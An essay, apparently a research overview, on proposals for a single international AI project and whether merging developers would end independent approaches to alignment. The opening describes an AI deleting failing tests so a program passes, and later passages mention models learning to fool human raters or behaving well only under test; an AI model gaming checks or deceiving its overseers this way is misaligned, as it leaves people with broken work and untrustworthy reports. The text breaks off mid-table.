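# A single international AI project and the loss of independent approaches to alignment

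## One joint project in place of several AI developers

A handful of companies separately build the world's most capable AI systems. Several researchers have proposed that governments instead build such systems together in one shared institution. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, two American proposals from 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, neither of which came into force.

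A joint project is attractive because developers that pool their money and stop competing can be more careful. But each company now chooses for itself how to keep its systems doing what people want, and a single institution would make that choice once for everybody.

### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A model starts as a huge set of numbers. The developer gives it text, code and images, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers after each error. Over months, the model learns to write, program and reason. The developer then trains it further to be a useful assistant, tests it, and sells access to it.

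The first stage keeps most companies out of the business. As of September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run, and they managed it only once or twice a year. A run takes months and ties up a large part of a company's computing power. Testing a safety idea at full scale takes a large run of its own if the idea requires building the model differently from the start, and no company has the resources to try many such ideas side by side.

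### Alignment, and three ways to go about it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when they cannot check what it does. This can be difficult even with ordinary requests. Suppose an engineer asks a system to change a program so that it passes all its automated tests, and the system deletes the tests that fail. The program now passes every remaining test, which literally satisfies the request, but none of its faults have been fixed.

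An engineer who looks at the changes will catch this trick in a minute, but the worry is about the same behaviour in work too long or too difficult for anyone to check. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares the situation to a contract. One party can never write down everything it expects of the other, and a highly competent partner can keep to the wording while defeating the purpose. On this view, greater capability does not solve the problem and may well make loopholes easier to find.

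An alignment method is a technical way of producing or checking alignment. Three will do to show how much they can differ.

- **Training on human feedback.** People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one; the developer trains a second model to predict their picks, and then trains the main model to give answers that the second one rates highly.
- **Training on written principles.** The developer writes down rules of conduct, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in the light of them, and trains it on the results.
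- **Building systems that predict but do not act.** The developer builds a system that answers questions about what is true or what would happen, and gives it no goals to pursue and no means of pursuing them.

Each method depends on an assumption that could be false. Human feedback works only as far as people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Written principles work if the model comes to apply the rules as their writers intended, which is the contract problem again. A system that only predicts is safe as long as nobody sets it up to act, and there is money in doing so. Bengio thinks an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but would have far fewer commercial applications. A company's choice of method is therefore partly a business decision, and a publicly funded institution might choose differently for that reason alone.

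Nobody knows which of these methods will work on systems more capable than people. In 2023 Bengio wrote that researchers did not know how to build AI systems that were guaranteed to be safe. Three years later, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, researchers still have no comprehensive way to guarantee that advanced systems will behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. Evidence from today's models is of limited help, because people can still judge most of what those models produce.

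Developers therefore have to commit staff, computing power and their own models to one alignment method or mix of methods before anyone knows which will work. Such a commitment is an alignment bet. Frontier developers mostly bet on mixtures, and each company chooses its own. Some smaller organisations make narrower bets. The start-up Conjecture, for instance, has investigated a design it calls Cognitive Emulation, which Singh describes as an attempt to limit what a system can do and to make it reason in ways that humans can understand and control. A developer can change its bet later, but this is difficult because its engineers will have built their tools, their training data and much of their expertise around the old one.

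### Joint projects, exclusive and additive

A joint project is an institution, sponsored and overseen by several governments, that does AI research or builds AI models. Many of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Some authors define AGI differently. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, reserves the term for AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

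OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described three possible endgames for AI to his staff. In one, the main AI companies would merge, or would channel their research through a single international consortium that supplies frontier models to the participating nations. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that OpenAI staff heard this called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Altman reportedly prefers an international inspectorate that would leave the companies separate.

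A joint project promises two benefits, the first of which is shared costs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had in 2019, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. The data centre for such a training run would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. These projections extend the trends of 2024 and assume that more computation will keep increasing capability. If they are roughly right, very few companies can keep competing, and governments that want a say in AI development have a reason to share the cost.

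A single project could also reduce racing, in which developers cut time or effort spent on safety for fear that a competitor will get ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably shorten the time available for alignment work and draw researchers and money away from it. The competitive pressure already exists. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and later acknowledged that the pause had set it back against competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers who merged into a single project could pause without losing ground to one another, though they could still lose ground to any developer that stayed out.

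How much a joint project would change depends mainly on what happens to other developers. In an exclusive project, the members ban frontier training everywhere outside it. Under Forethought's draft of such a project, member countries would agree to stop all their own frontier training runs, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. An additive project works alongside existing developers without closing any of them. Bengio has proposed something like this, a network of independent, mostly publicly funded non-profit laboratories that would build defences against dangerous AI and share useful by-products with academic and industrial laboratories.

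A joint project that starts alongside other developers can later absorb them. Belfield proposes a phased partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot that leaves other projects intact, then gradually increase investment, and later absorb the remaining projects. A country that joins the pilot may find some years later that it belongs to something close to the only frontier developer in the allied world, even though nobody decided at any one point to give up the alternatives.

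### Four decisions become one

If four frontier developers merged, one group of people, rather than four, would decide how to align a frontier model.

If the four companies differed more than real ones do, one might rely on human feedback, another on written principles, a third might build systems that only predict, and the last might use some mixture. If capable models then turned out to learn to fool the people who rate their answers, the first company would be in trouble, and perhaps the last one too. The other two would still have working models, staff who know a different method, and some years of results. A merged project that had used human feedback for its main training run might discover the flaw just as fast. But no comparable model trained another way would exist, and the people who would have built one would have spent those years on the official method or left the field.

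Competing developers have both the expertise and the motive to find flaws in each other's systems, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists as a benefit of having several projects. A single project would have to get that scrutiny from its own employees, or from outsiders who have never trained a system on the same scale.

A merger certainly reduces the number of people free to choose between alignment methods, but it does not have to reduce the number of methods. A well-funded joint project could in principle pay for more methods than four companies pursue between them, including those with no commercial use. It could also drop any of them at a single meeting, and no company would be left to continue the work.

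The proposals cover the goals of alignment in more detail than its methods. Forethought's draft counts the alignment target (what the system should value and how it should behave) as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft's examples of major decisions do not include the choice of technical methods for reaching that target. Presumably, either a simple majority would make that choice, which the United States could supply alone with its 52% of the votes, or whichever company held the contract would.

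Writers on centralisation have mostly worried about things other than the loss of independent approaches to alignment. In 2024 Forethought judged it "very unclear" whether merging the Western AGI projects would be good or bad, and leaned towards bad because the merger would concentrate power. Forethought's 2026 draft lists "reduced innovation" among the drawbacks of centralising, but doesn't elaborate or include it among the author's main hesitations. The phrase could cover both AI capabilities and alignment. People who fear a race might welcome slower innovation in capabilities but would not want it in alignment, and a merger could easily slow both.

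Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest kind of merger, in which one institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI. They conceded that "a diversity of approaches and research groups would likely yield faster progress" in AI safety. They offered no evidence for this, and a claim about speed does not show that several developers would be safer overall. Bengio, who wants many laboratories, likewise says that research thrives when groups pursue diverse approaches independently and share their progress. Both sides therefore accept that a merger would sacrifice some of this benefit, but they disagree about how much loss is acceptable to stop the race.

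How much a merger would lose depends first on how different the developers' current approaches to alignment are. If the frontier developers all use much the same methods, a single flaw could cause all their efforts to fail, and merging them would lose very little.

Whether a joint project is safer than several developers also depends on whether one success is enough. Rendall and colleagues write that if one state finds out how to align powerful systems and shares the method, the others will probably adopt it. In that case, each extra independent attempt improves the world's chances. But they also warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If a single failure is enough for catastrophe, having fewer developers would be safer, because any of them could fail.

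Separate companies might be able to get some of the benefits of a merger by agreement, and they are already trying. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The work started from a proposal by Hassabis, who is also associated with the merger plan. By 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The companies' common standards would leave room for different technical approaches, People Matters notes. If such agreements hold, they could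 provide some of the relief from competitive pressure that a merger would, while the companies go on choosing their own methods. It is far from clear that they would hold between companies with this much at stake, let alone between the United States and China.

Two teams inside a joint project can pursue opposing approaches to alignment if each has its own computing power and a leader who can refuse to switch. But they still share a budget, and someone above them has the authority to end the competition.

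## What the proposals would merge and what they would forbid

Proposals that often share a name differ greatly in who would hold that authority and over how many developers. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, reduces the many competing descriptions of a CERN for AI to five concepts. To judge which would be worth having, it proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that rates the pressure a firm faces from rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The tool could help a government decide whether to found a new organisation, but it is less help in assessing how that organisation would affect everyone else's alignment work.

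The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, reportedly found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI". They include a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models, a scheme for European computing power, and a joint project that builds frontier models. This summary comes from a discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay's author drafted the summary with the AI model Claude, so the counts deserve some caution.

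Four questions separate the proposals better than their names do:

- Does the institution build frontier models itself?
- Does it ban others from building them?
- Who chooses the alignment method?
- Does the work happen at one site or several?

The ban on development outside the joint project matters most for independent approaches to alignment, because without it other developers could keep pursuing their own approaches whatever the joint project did. The real CERN offers no precedent for such a ban, since it has never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator.

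### Research centres that would close nobody

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first called for a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind rather than safety. He argued that some problems might be too complex for individual laboratories and of too little financial interest to companies such as Google and Facebook. In October 2023 he applied the same argument to safety. Every large technology company was making some effort, but he thought their combined efforts had not yielded much. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, or that users could not trick it into breaking its rules. He considered Anthropic's method of training on written principles the best idea available but still inadequate, and he saw few others "even on the table".

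Marcus objected to leaving alignment to companies because he thought they had too few good ideas, and he saw a public laboratory as a way to get more. He also wanted governments to license AI systems and review their safety before release, which assumes that companies would keep making them. *CERN for AI*, by the European confederation of AI laboratories CLAIRE, uses the phrase to mean publicly owned computing infrastructure with research attached, an idea CLAIRE has promoted since 2018. Neither proposal would shut down existing developers.

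*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an international safety laboratory called the AI Safety Project. It would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and agreements giving it access to the leading developers' models. It would recruit experts to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse, and would publish its safety findings. Its leaders would decide which questions to pursue only for the Project itself.

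The agreements on access would be hard to get, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or learn enough to reproduce it, and those are a company's most valuable secrets. But Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests of a model's behaviour with roughly the access a customer has. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs the weights, but an older model's weights may be enough. Neither kind of access would let the Project try an alignment method that requires training a frontier model differently from the start. It would have to do a large training run itself or find a company willing to do one.

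Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and they suggest dual appointments as a remedy. But dual appointments mainly address where researchers work. If twenty researchers leave a company for the Project, the field has no more researchers than before, and the company's own approach to alignment is weaker. An additive project therefore adds less than its headcount suggests, unless it brings in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Ho and colleagues hope that its prestige and computing power would attract such people.

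Their other relevant proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies to spread access to advanced AI. They compare it to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries. It could develop systems or buy access to existing ones, adapt them for countries that companies serve badly, and use them for defence, such as repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure. It would not ban other developers, but states could make access conditional on accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

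If the Collaborative bought its models from an existing developer, it would also get that developer's alignment method, and users in more countries would then depend on that method working. A Collaborative that trained its own models could choose a different method, and Ho and colleagues expect that it would do safety research in either case. But they also see a danger in its purpose, because the systems most useful to distribute may also be the easiest to misuse.

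### The European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to have a laboratory that would eventually work at the frontier. Its *CERN for AI* made the general case for computing infrastructure on which Europe could build its own frontier models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) developed this into an institutional design and estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

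The laboratory proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues would study what makes general-purpose AI trustworthy, scale up the promising results into advanced systems, and develop applications and hardware. Its mission statement commits it to betting on several approaches. Its unusually lenient standard for success is that the gains should justify the whole laboratory even if only about a tenth of the programmes reached their goals. The laboratory would also favour programmes that neither universities nor companies are likely to pursue. For alignment, this may be the most important rule in the design, because it directs the laboratory towards approaches that nobody else is trying.

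At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as interpretability and new kinds of model whose outputs stay within mathematically proven limits. The think tank expects money to shift towards quick results without this minimum. Applied to the whole budget, the share would be at least €7.5 billion over three years.

The laboratory's programme directors would have wide freedom to fund work at universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle the research that needs more secrecy. Two independent boards of experts would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and how it scaled up and released its systems. The member countries would keep ultimate control, so they could end an approach they disliked, but only inside their own laboratory. The members would initially be the countries of the European Union and the European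 Economic Area, along with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

Petropoulos and colleagues want close ties with industry from the start, partly to bring in money and partly because Europe often fails to turn research into products. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports a different view from Cairne (formerly CLAIRE), which says CERN takes only public money to protect its decisions from private interests. The disagreement matters for alignment because a laboratory that needs industrial partners will have some incentive to favour methods that lead to saleable products, and companies already have that incentive without public help.

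European politicians have been more willing to use the label "CERN for AI" than to create the institution. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion of EU funding for a partnership called InvestAI, within a broader €200 billion of public and private investment. Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that Max Reddel, who co-wrote the blueprint, called the sum "very promising" but asked where the partnership would be and how it would be run. According to the Science|Business article, none of the Commission's initiatives contains a CERN for AI.

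The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar plan for a wider group of countries, which it calls bridge powers. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. The Airbus comparison shows the plan's ambition, since Airbus entered a market that American companies dominated. The members would pool the first and most expensive stage of training. They would also concentrate on research that does not depend on matching the largest computing budgets, to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. The Initiative thinks industries that need reliable AI would be willing customers. If so, the project would be one more frontier developer, with a commercial reason to invest in reliability.

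### Projects that would be the only frontier developer

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses the same analogy for a monopoly, describing a CERN for AI that would bring all frontier training runs into one facility. A separate inspection agency would enforce this through the supply of chips, allowing only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practices to accumulate large amounts of computing power. Models would leave the facility under the agency's supervision.

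MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the most detailed proposal for such a monopoly. To enforce the monopoly, members would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Since a developer might buy chips instead of renting them, members would also restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to this.

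The MAGIC proposal suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. Forethought's draft of January 2026 lets member countries train models with up to 10²⁷ operations without asking permission. An advocate of an exclusive project now thinks control needs to begin at that level, which is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Today, a ban at MAGIC's limit would cover models far behind the frontier, including some that outside researchers would need to test alignment methods.

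MAGIC would also decide much about methods in advance. Hausenloy and colleagues distrust how companies currently build AI, by training huge models on data without anyone understanding their internal computations. MAGIC would restrict that approach and look for designs that are safe from the start. Its researchers would first try to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe, then expand it slowly, and stop if the proof failed.

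Most of what frontier developers know about alignment concerns the kind of model MAGIC would restrict. MAGIC would therefore close the companies and abandon much of what they had learned, in favour of designs that Hausenloy and colleagues admit lack substantial evidence. One of their examples is Cognitive Emulation, the approach of the start-up Conjecture, where Miotti worked. It isn't improper for a researcher to recommend his company's idea, but the recommendation matters much more under a monopoly, because if Cognitive Emulation failed, the world's only legal frontier developer would have to start again.

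The secrecy rules would make it harder for anyone to take a rejected idea elsewhere. Scientists would work in separate compartments and sign agreements under which they could be imprisoned for disclosing classified information, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left. Safety research outside MAGIC would continue, for instance on interpretability and mathematical proofs, and in some versions MAGIC would lend those researchers computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a looser fallback in which fewer than ten coordinated laboratories would each set their own scientific direction.

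The philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's 2026 draft, models his proposal on a more conventional organisation, Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s and voted in proportion to their investment. His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

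MacAskill calls his support for an international project tentative, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and doesn't currently plan to develop the work further. His draft is still concrete enough to check. The main proposal bans outside frontier training without exception, but the draft treaty in the appendix allows a training run above 10²⁷ operations if the project approves it and can verify that the resulting model will not be able to automate much of AI research. Non-member countries that respect the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that ignore it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

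The project would pay its contractors for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down, as a precaution against the United States seizing the project once it had built AGI.

Shares determine votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing another 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes. Under the main proposal, major decisions such as the alignment target would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty would require only two thirds of the votes.

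This discrepancy could matter if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted toward the total. The United States would then have 52 of 77 votes, about 67.5%, and could settle the alignment target alone under the treaty's rule. Under the main proposal's rule, it would still have to persuade five other founders. MacAskill puts the American share of the votes at 52%, so he presumably did not intend the United States to have that power, but a real treaty would have to rule it out.

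The treaty also counts the choice of contractor as a major decision, and a contractor would bring its own staff, tools and approach to alignment. If the members picked Anthropic over OpenAI, they would in effect be picking Anthropic's methods for training frontier models, whether or not anyone had compared the two companies' methods. MAGIC would rely entirely on new methods, while Intelsat for AGI would more likely continue one existing approach and end the competing ones.

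### A merger by small steps

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a project that might start alongside existing AI projects and end as a near-monopoly. He calls his proposal the "5-4-5 Plan", after the levels he wants the project to reach in security, safety and capability, in that order. A small coalition of companies and countries would first develop highly secure chips and data centres. They would then combine their safety research, scale up AI well beyond human intelligence, and distribute the benefits.

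Companies would join gradually. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody took a large commercial risk at once. Members could also make promises that bound them only once enough others had signed. Brundage leaves open whether competing with the project would be illegal, and says this may depend on how far the project has progressed. Smaller AI projects would be outside its scope. He would like the United States to lead from the beginning, hopes that every country will eventually take part, and thinks the question of China cannot be put off for long.

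In the safety stage, alignment methods could be compared better than they are now. Companies would attack each other's models to find flaws, which they now mostly do only after a model is on sale. Outside scientists would study the most capable systems under secure conditions. The companies would also resolve the differences between their safety policies and agree on one plan for the next stage.

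The project could not then scale up everything, so its members would put their computing power and best people behind one system or a few. Brundage expects the safety work to create some pressure to consolidate, because some designs and teams will have done better on the tests. Picking an alignment method by test results is more sensible than voting on contractors, but it still relies on tests of weaker systems to predict what will work on much stronger ones. After the choice, the companies behind the other approaches would be contributing their resources to the chosen one.

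Brundage wants power over the project to be widely shared even though its capabilities would be concentrated. Governments and the public would help set rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk is acceptable, and randomly selected people might make some of the decisions. Many more people would have a say in what the system is for, but a dissenting group of engineers would not get the means to train a different one.

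### What would be left of independent alignment work

The table compares the main designs on the four questions. Where a proposal does not specify who would choose the alignment method, the entry gives the most likely person or body.

| Proposal | Builds frontier models? | Bans others? | Who chooses the alignment method? | One site or several? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN for AI safety (2023) | Not its main purpose | No | Its researchers; companies keep their own | Unspecified |
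| AI Safety Project (2023) | No, studies companies' models | No | Its leaders; companies keep their own | Unspecified |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Possibly, or buys access | No | Often the supplying company | Unspecified |
| MAGIC (2023) | Yes | Yes | MAGIC, with a preference for new designs | One, or fewer than ten as a fallback |
| European CERN for AI (2025) | Eventually | No | Programme directors, under member states | Several, through outside partners |
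| 5-4-5 Plan | Yes | Undecided | The coalition, after joint testing | Possibly several |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Yes, through contractors | Yes, with exceptions | Mostly the contractor | Several, half the computing in the US |

The number of sites is a poor guide to independence. Intelsat for AGI would spread its data centres over several countries but train its models in the way its contractor thought best. Two teams in one building could take entirely different approaches. Bengio's network of publicly funded laboratories is different because each laboratory would be independent, and the distance between them would matter little.

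A ban on frontier training would still allow some alignment research. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a university or start-up could train a model below 10²⁷ operations by whatever method it liked, but it would need permission to test whether the method still worked on a model as capable as the project's own. The project would also control the limit and could change it as algorithms improved, so the only frontier developer would decide how large a model its critics could build. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC lower its limit over time because better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, but this would restrict outsiders to smaller and smaller runs.

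MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and the Future of Life Institute's single facility would end independent approaches to alignment at the frontier, apart from any exceptions they granted, but would allow smaller-scale research to continue. The 5-4-5 Plan could end most of these independent approaches without a ban if enough companies joined. The safety centres and the European laboratory would increase the number of approaches if they tried something different and did not simply hire people away from the companies. The Frontier AI Collaborative might not change the number.

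If *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is right, the proposals that threaten independent work are also the least likely to happen. The essay argues that pausing development and merging all the companies would improve safety, but that almost no one openly advocates this and the companies' heads would not accept it. The version with political support, mostly in Europe, is a new laboratory that tries to catch up. Without a pause elsewhere, it would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. A research centre with no power over companies would not change their incentives. The essay argues instead for a treaty that sets limits on dangerous AI now, followed by an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

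The objection about catching up is hard to dismiss. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, while their laboratory would have roughly €10–12 billion a year. They reply that money is not everything, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with comparatively modest resources. In a comment on the blog Silicon Continent, a co-author of an earlier CERN for AI proposal says they have moved away from supporting a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier.

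Political impossibility is a weaker objection, because it may be temporary. MacAskill worked out his design in case some event suddenly changed what governments would accept, and a plan that already existed would then have an advantage.

The essay also assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will rather than research, and it concedes that people who disagree may reach a different conclusion. If nobody yet knows how to align systems more capable than people, a laboratory behind the frontier could still be worth having. It could train a model of last year's size by a method no company uses and publish the result. Petropoulos and colleagues hope such research will shape the whole field. That would require a leading company to change how it trains its models because of a slower laboratory's findings, and none of the additive proposals would give anyone the power to make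 it do so.

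## What methodological pluralism is and how much of it exists now

Methodological pluralism is the pursuit of several approaches that rest on different assumptions, led by people who are free to make different choices. Approaches that share an assumption can fail together. If two methods both need human raters to notice a bad answer, a model that learns to fool raters will defeat both. The freedom to choose matters because someone has to be able to keep working on an approach after everyone else has given up on it.

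A large number of organisations doesn't prove pluralism, because ten companies could hire from the same few teams and copy each other's published methods. Running one method ten times protects against bad luck, such as a corrupted dataset, but not against a false assumption in the method, which would give all ten runs the same flaw.

People also confuse methodological pluralism with variety in the values that developers give their models. One company may want a blunt model and another a gentle one, but both may use the same training methods. Anthropic describes research that used more than 300,000 scenarios to force models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, but so did models from the same company, which makes different behaviour weak evidence of different methods.

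Suppose three companies choose to use the same training recipe. They have almost no pluralism at present, because a flaw in the recipe would affect all three. They could have more next year, since any of them can drop the recipe without asking the others, but they would lose that option if they merged.

A single institution could have three teams working on methods that would fail for different reasons: one trains a model on human feedback, another builds a system that only predicts, and a third looks for designs whose safety it can prove. But if the director can move everybody to the favoured method after one good result, the institution has a varied research programme without pluralism. This distinction matters little until one of the teams falls behind and may lose its funding.

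Companies already hedge to a limited extent by using several safety methods at once. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes "defense in depth" among its principles, which means layering safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Anthropic pursues a broad portfolio of tests and tools alongside its training method, partly because a method that works now might fail on more capable models. These measures are worth having, but in each company the same management chooses all of them.

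### Kitcher's argument for spreading effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known argument for spreading effort across competing theories. He imagines chemists in April 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In the morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and at noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession works on phlogiston before noon and on the new chemistry soon afterwards. Each chemist is being reasonable, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because, with the theories so close, some chemists should have been working on each all along.

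He makes the point precise with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed given unlimited effort, where p₁ is the larger. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less and less. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. A community of N people then has the best chance if the number using the likelier method is

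n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

As long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, some people should use the less likely method.

For example, if p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, a hundred researchers who all use the likelier method have about a 60% chance of success. If 57 of them use it and 43 use the other, the chance rises to about 83%. With only ten researchers, the chance is highest if all ten use the likelier method, because it would still benefit from many more people.

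Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If one method could use the entire community, everyone should again work on the one more likely to succeed. This is a real problem for alignment. If the world can afford only one or two frontier-scale training runs for testing new ideas, splitting the computing power might leave every idea only partly tested. A joint project's larger budget could help.

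Self-interest can produce a good split of researchers between methods without anybody planning it. In Kitcher's story, high-minded chemists all choose the likelier method and never find the structure, which only the other method could have revealed. Chemists who want a prize do better, because some choose the less popular method to share the prize with fewer people. With the numbers above, prize-seekers would split about 72 to 28, giving an 81% chance of success. Competing AI companies may have a similar reason to differ, although few customers choose a product for its alignment method.

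Researchers competing for a prize can still all get stuck on one method, even in a large community, because one person who switches to another method can't achieve enough alone. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can move their whole group. A frontier developer is such a group, and it also has its own computing power.

Kitcher's argument does not require separate companies. He imagines a philosopher-monarch who controls every scientist and would assign some of them to the weaker theory. The head of a joint project could do the same. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) likewise argues that a good distribution of research effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. But Kitcher's monarch judges the merits of theories without error. A real director could in good faith close the programme that was right, which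 is why the definition of pluralism requires people who are free to disagree.

Nobody knows the odds that a given alignment method will succeed, so a government can't use the formula to decide how many teams to fund. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, who has criticised Kitcher's model together with Ryan Muldoon, describes an alternative in *Division of Cognitive Labor*. He treats research approaches as points in a landscape, where the height of each point is its payoff and scientists learn the heights only by exploring. This is closer to alignment research, where a developer may have to work on a method for years before learning how promising it is.

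The assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer fits alignment worst. A developer whose model behaves well in every test may have aligned it, or may only have trained it to behave well in tests. Several teams could therefore announce success, and the world might adopt the wrong method. Rival teams would have good reason to look for flaws in each other's results, but pluralism would still help less than it does in the molecule example.

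### The developers' methods compared

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly prefer cultivating a model's judgement to giving it clear rules, though they include a few absolute prohibitions. They argue that rules often fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and that a narrow rule can teach a broad and unwelcome lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this is useless, might learn that covering itself matters more than helping the person.

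The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance, where an earlier version only listed principles. Claude models use it to write much of their successors' training material, including conversations, good answers and rankings of possible answers. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when its ethical views seem to favour doing so, in case training has given it bad values that nobody has noticed.

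OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, also starts from a written text. It teaches a model safety standards directly and trains it to reason through the relevant ones before it answers. Models that learn the standards from labelled examples have to infer them, which takes a lot of data and works badly in unfamiliar situations. Deliberative alignment is closer to following rules than Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, describes alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

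Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety gives a larger role to amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The method should favour honesty if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Training must come close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, and a system at that equilibrium must rarely make mistakes. The error rate must also stay low while the system keeps learning in use, and the remaining errors must not be able to cause unacceptable outcomes. Some answers can therefore be wrong, but human judgements, or a model's imitation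 of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough.

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, takes a different approach with its proposed "Scientist AI", which would only explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. The system could supervise companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

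| Developer | Main method | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Training on a constitution that explains its reasons | The model absorbs the intended values and applies them in new situations |
| OpenAI | Training the model to reason through written standards | The model's reasoning actually guides its behaviour |
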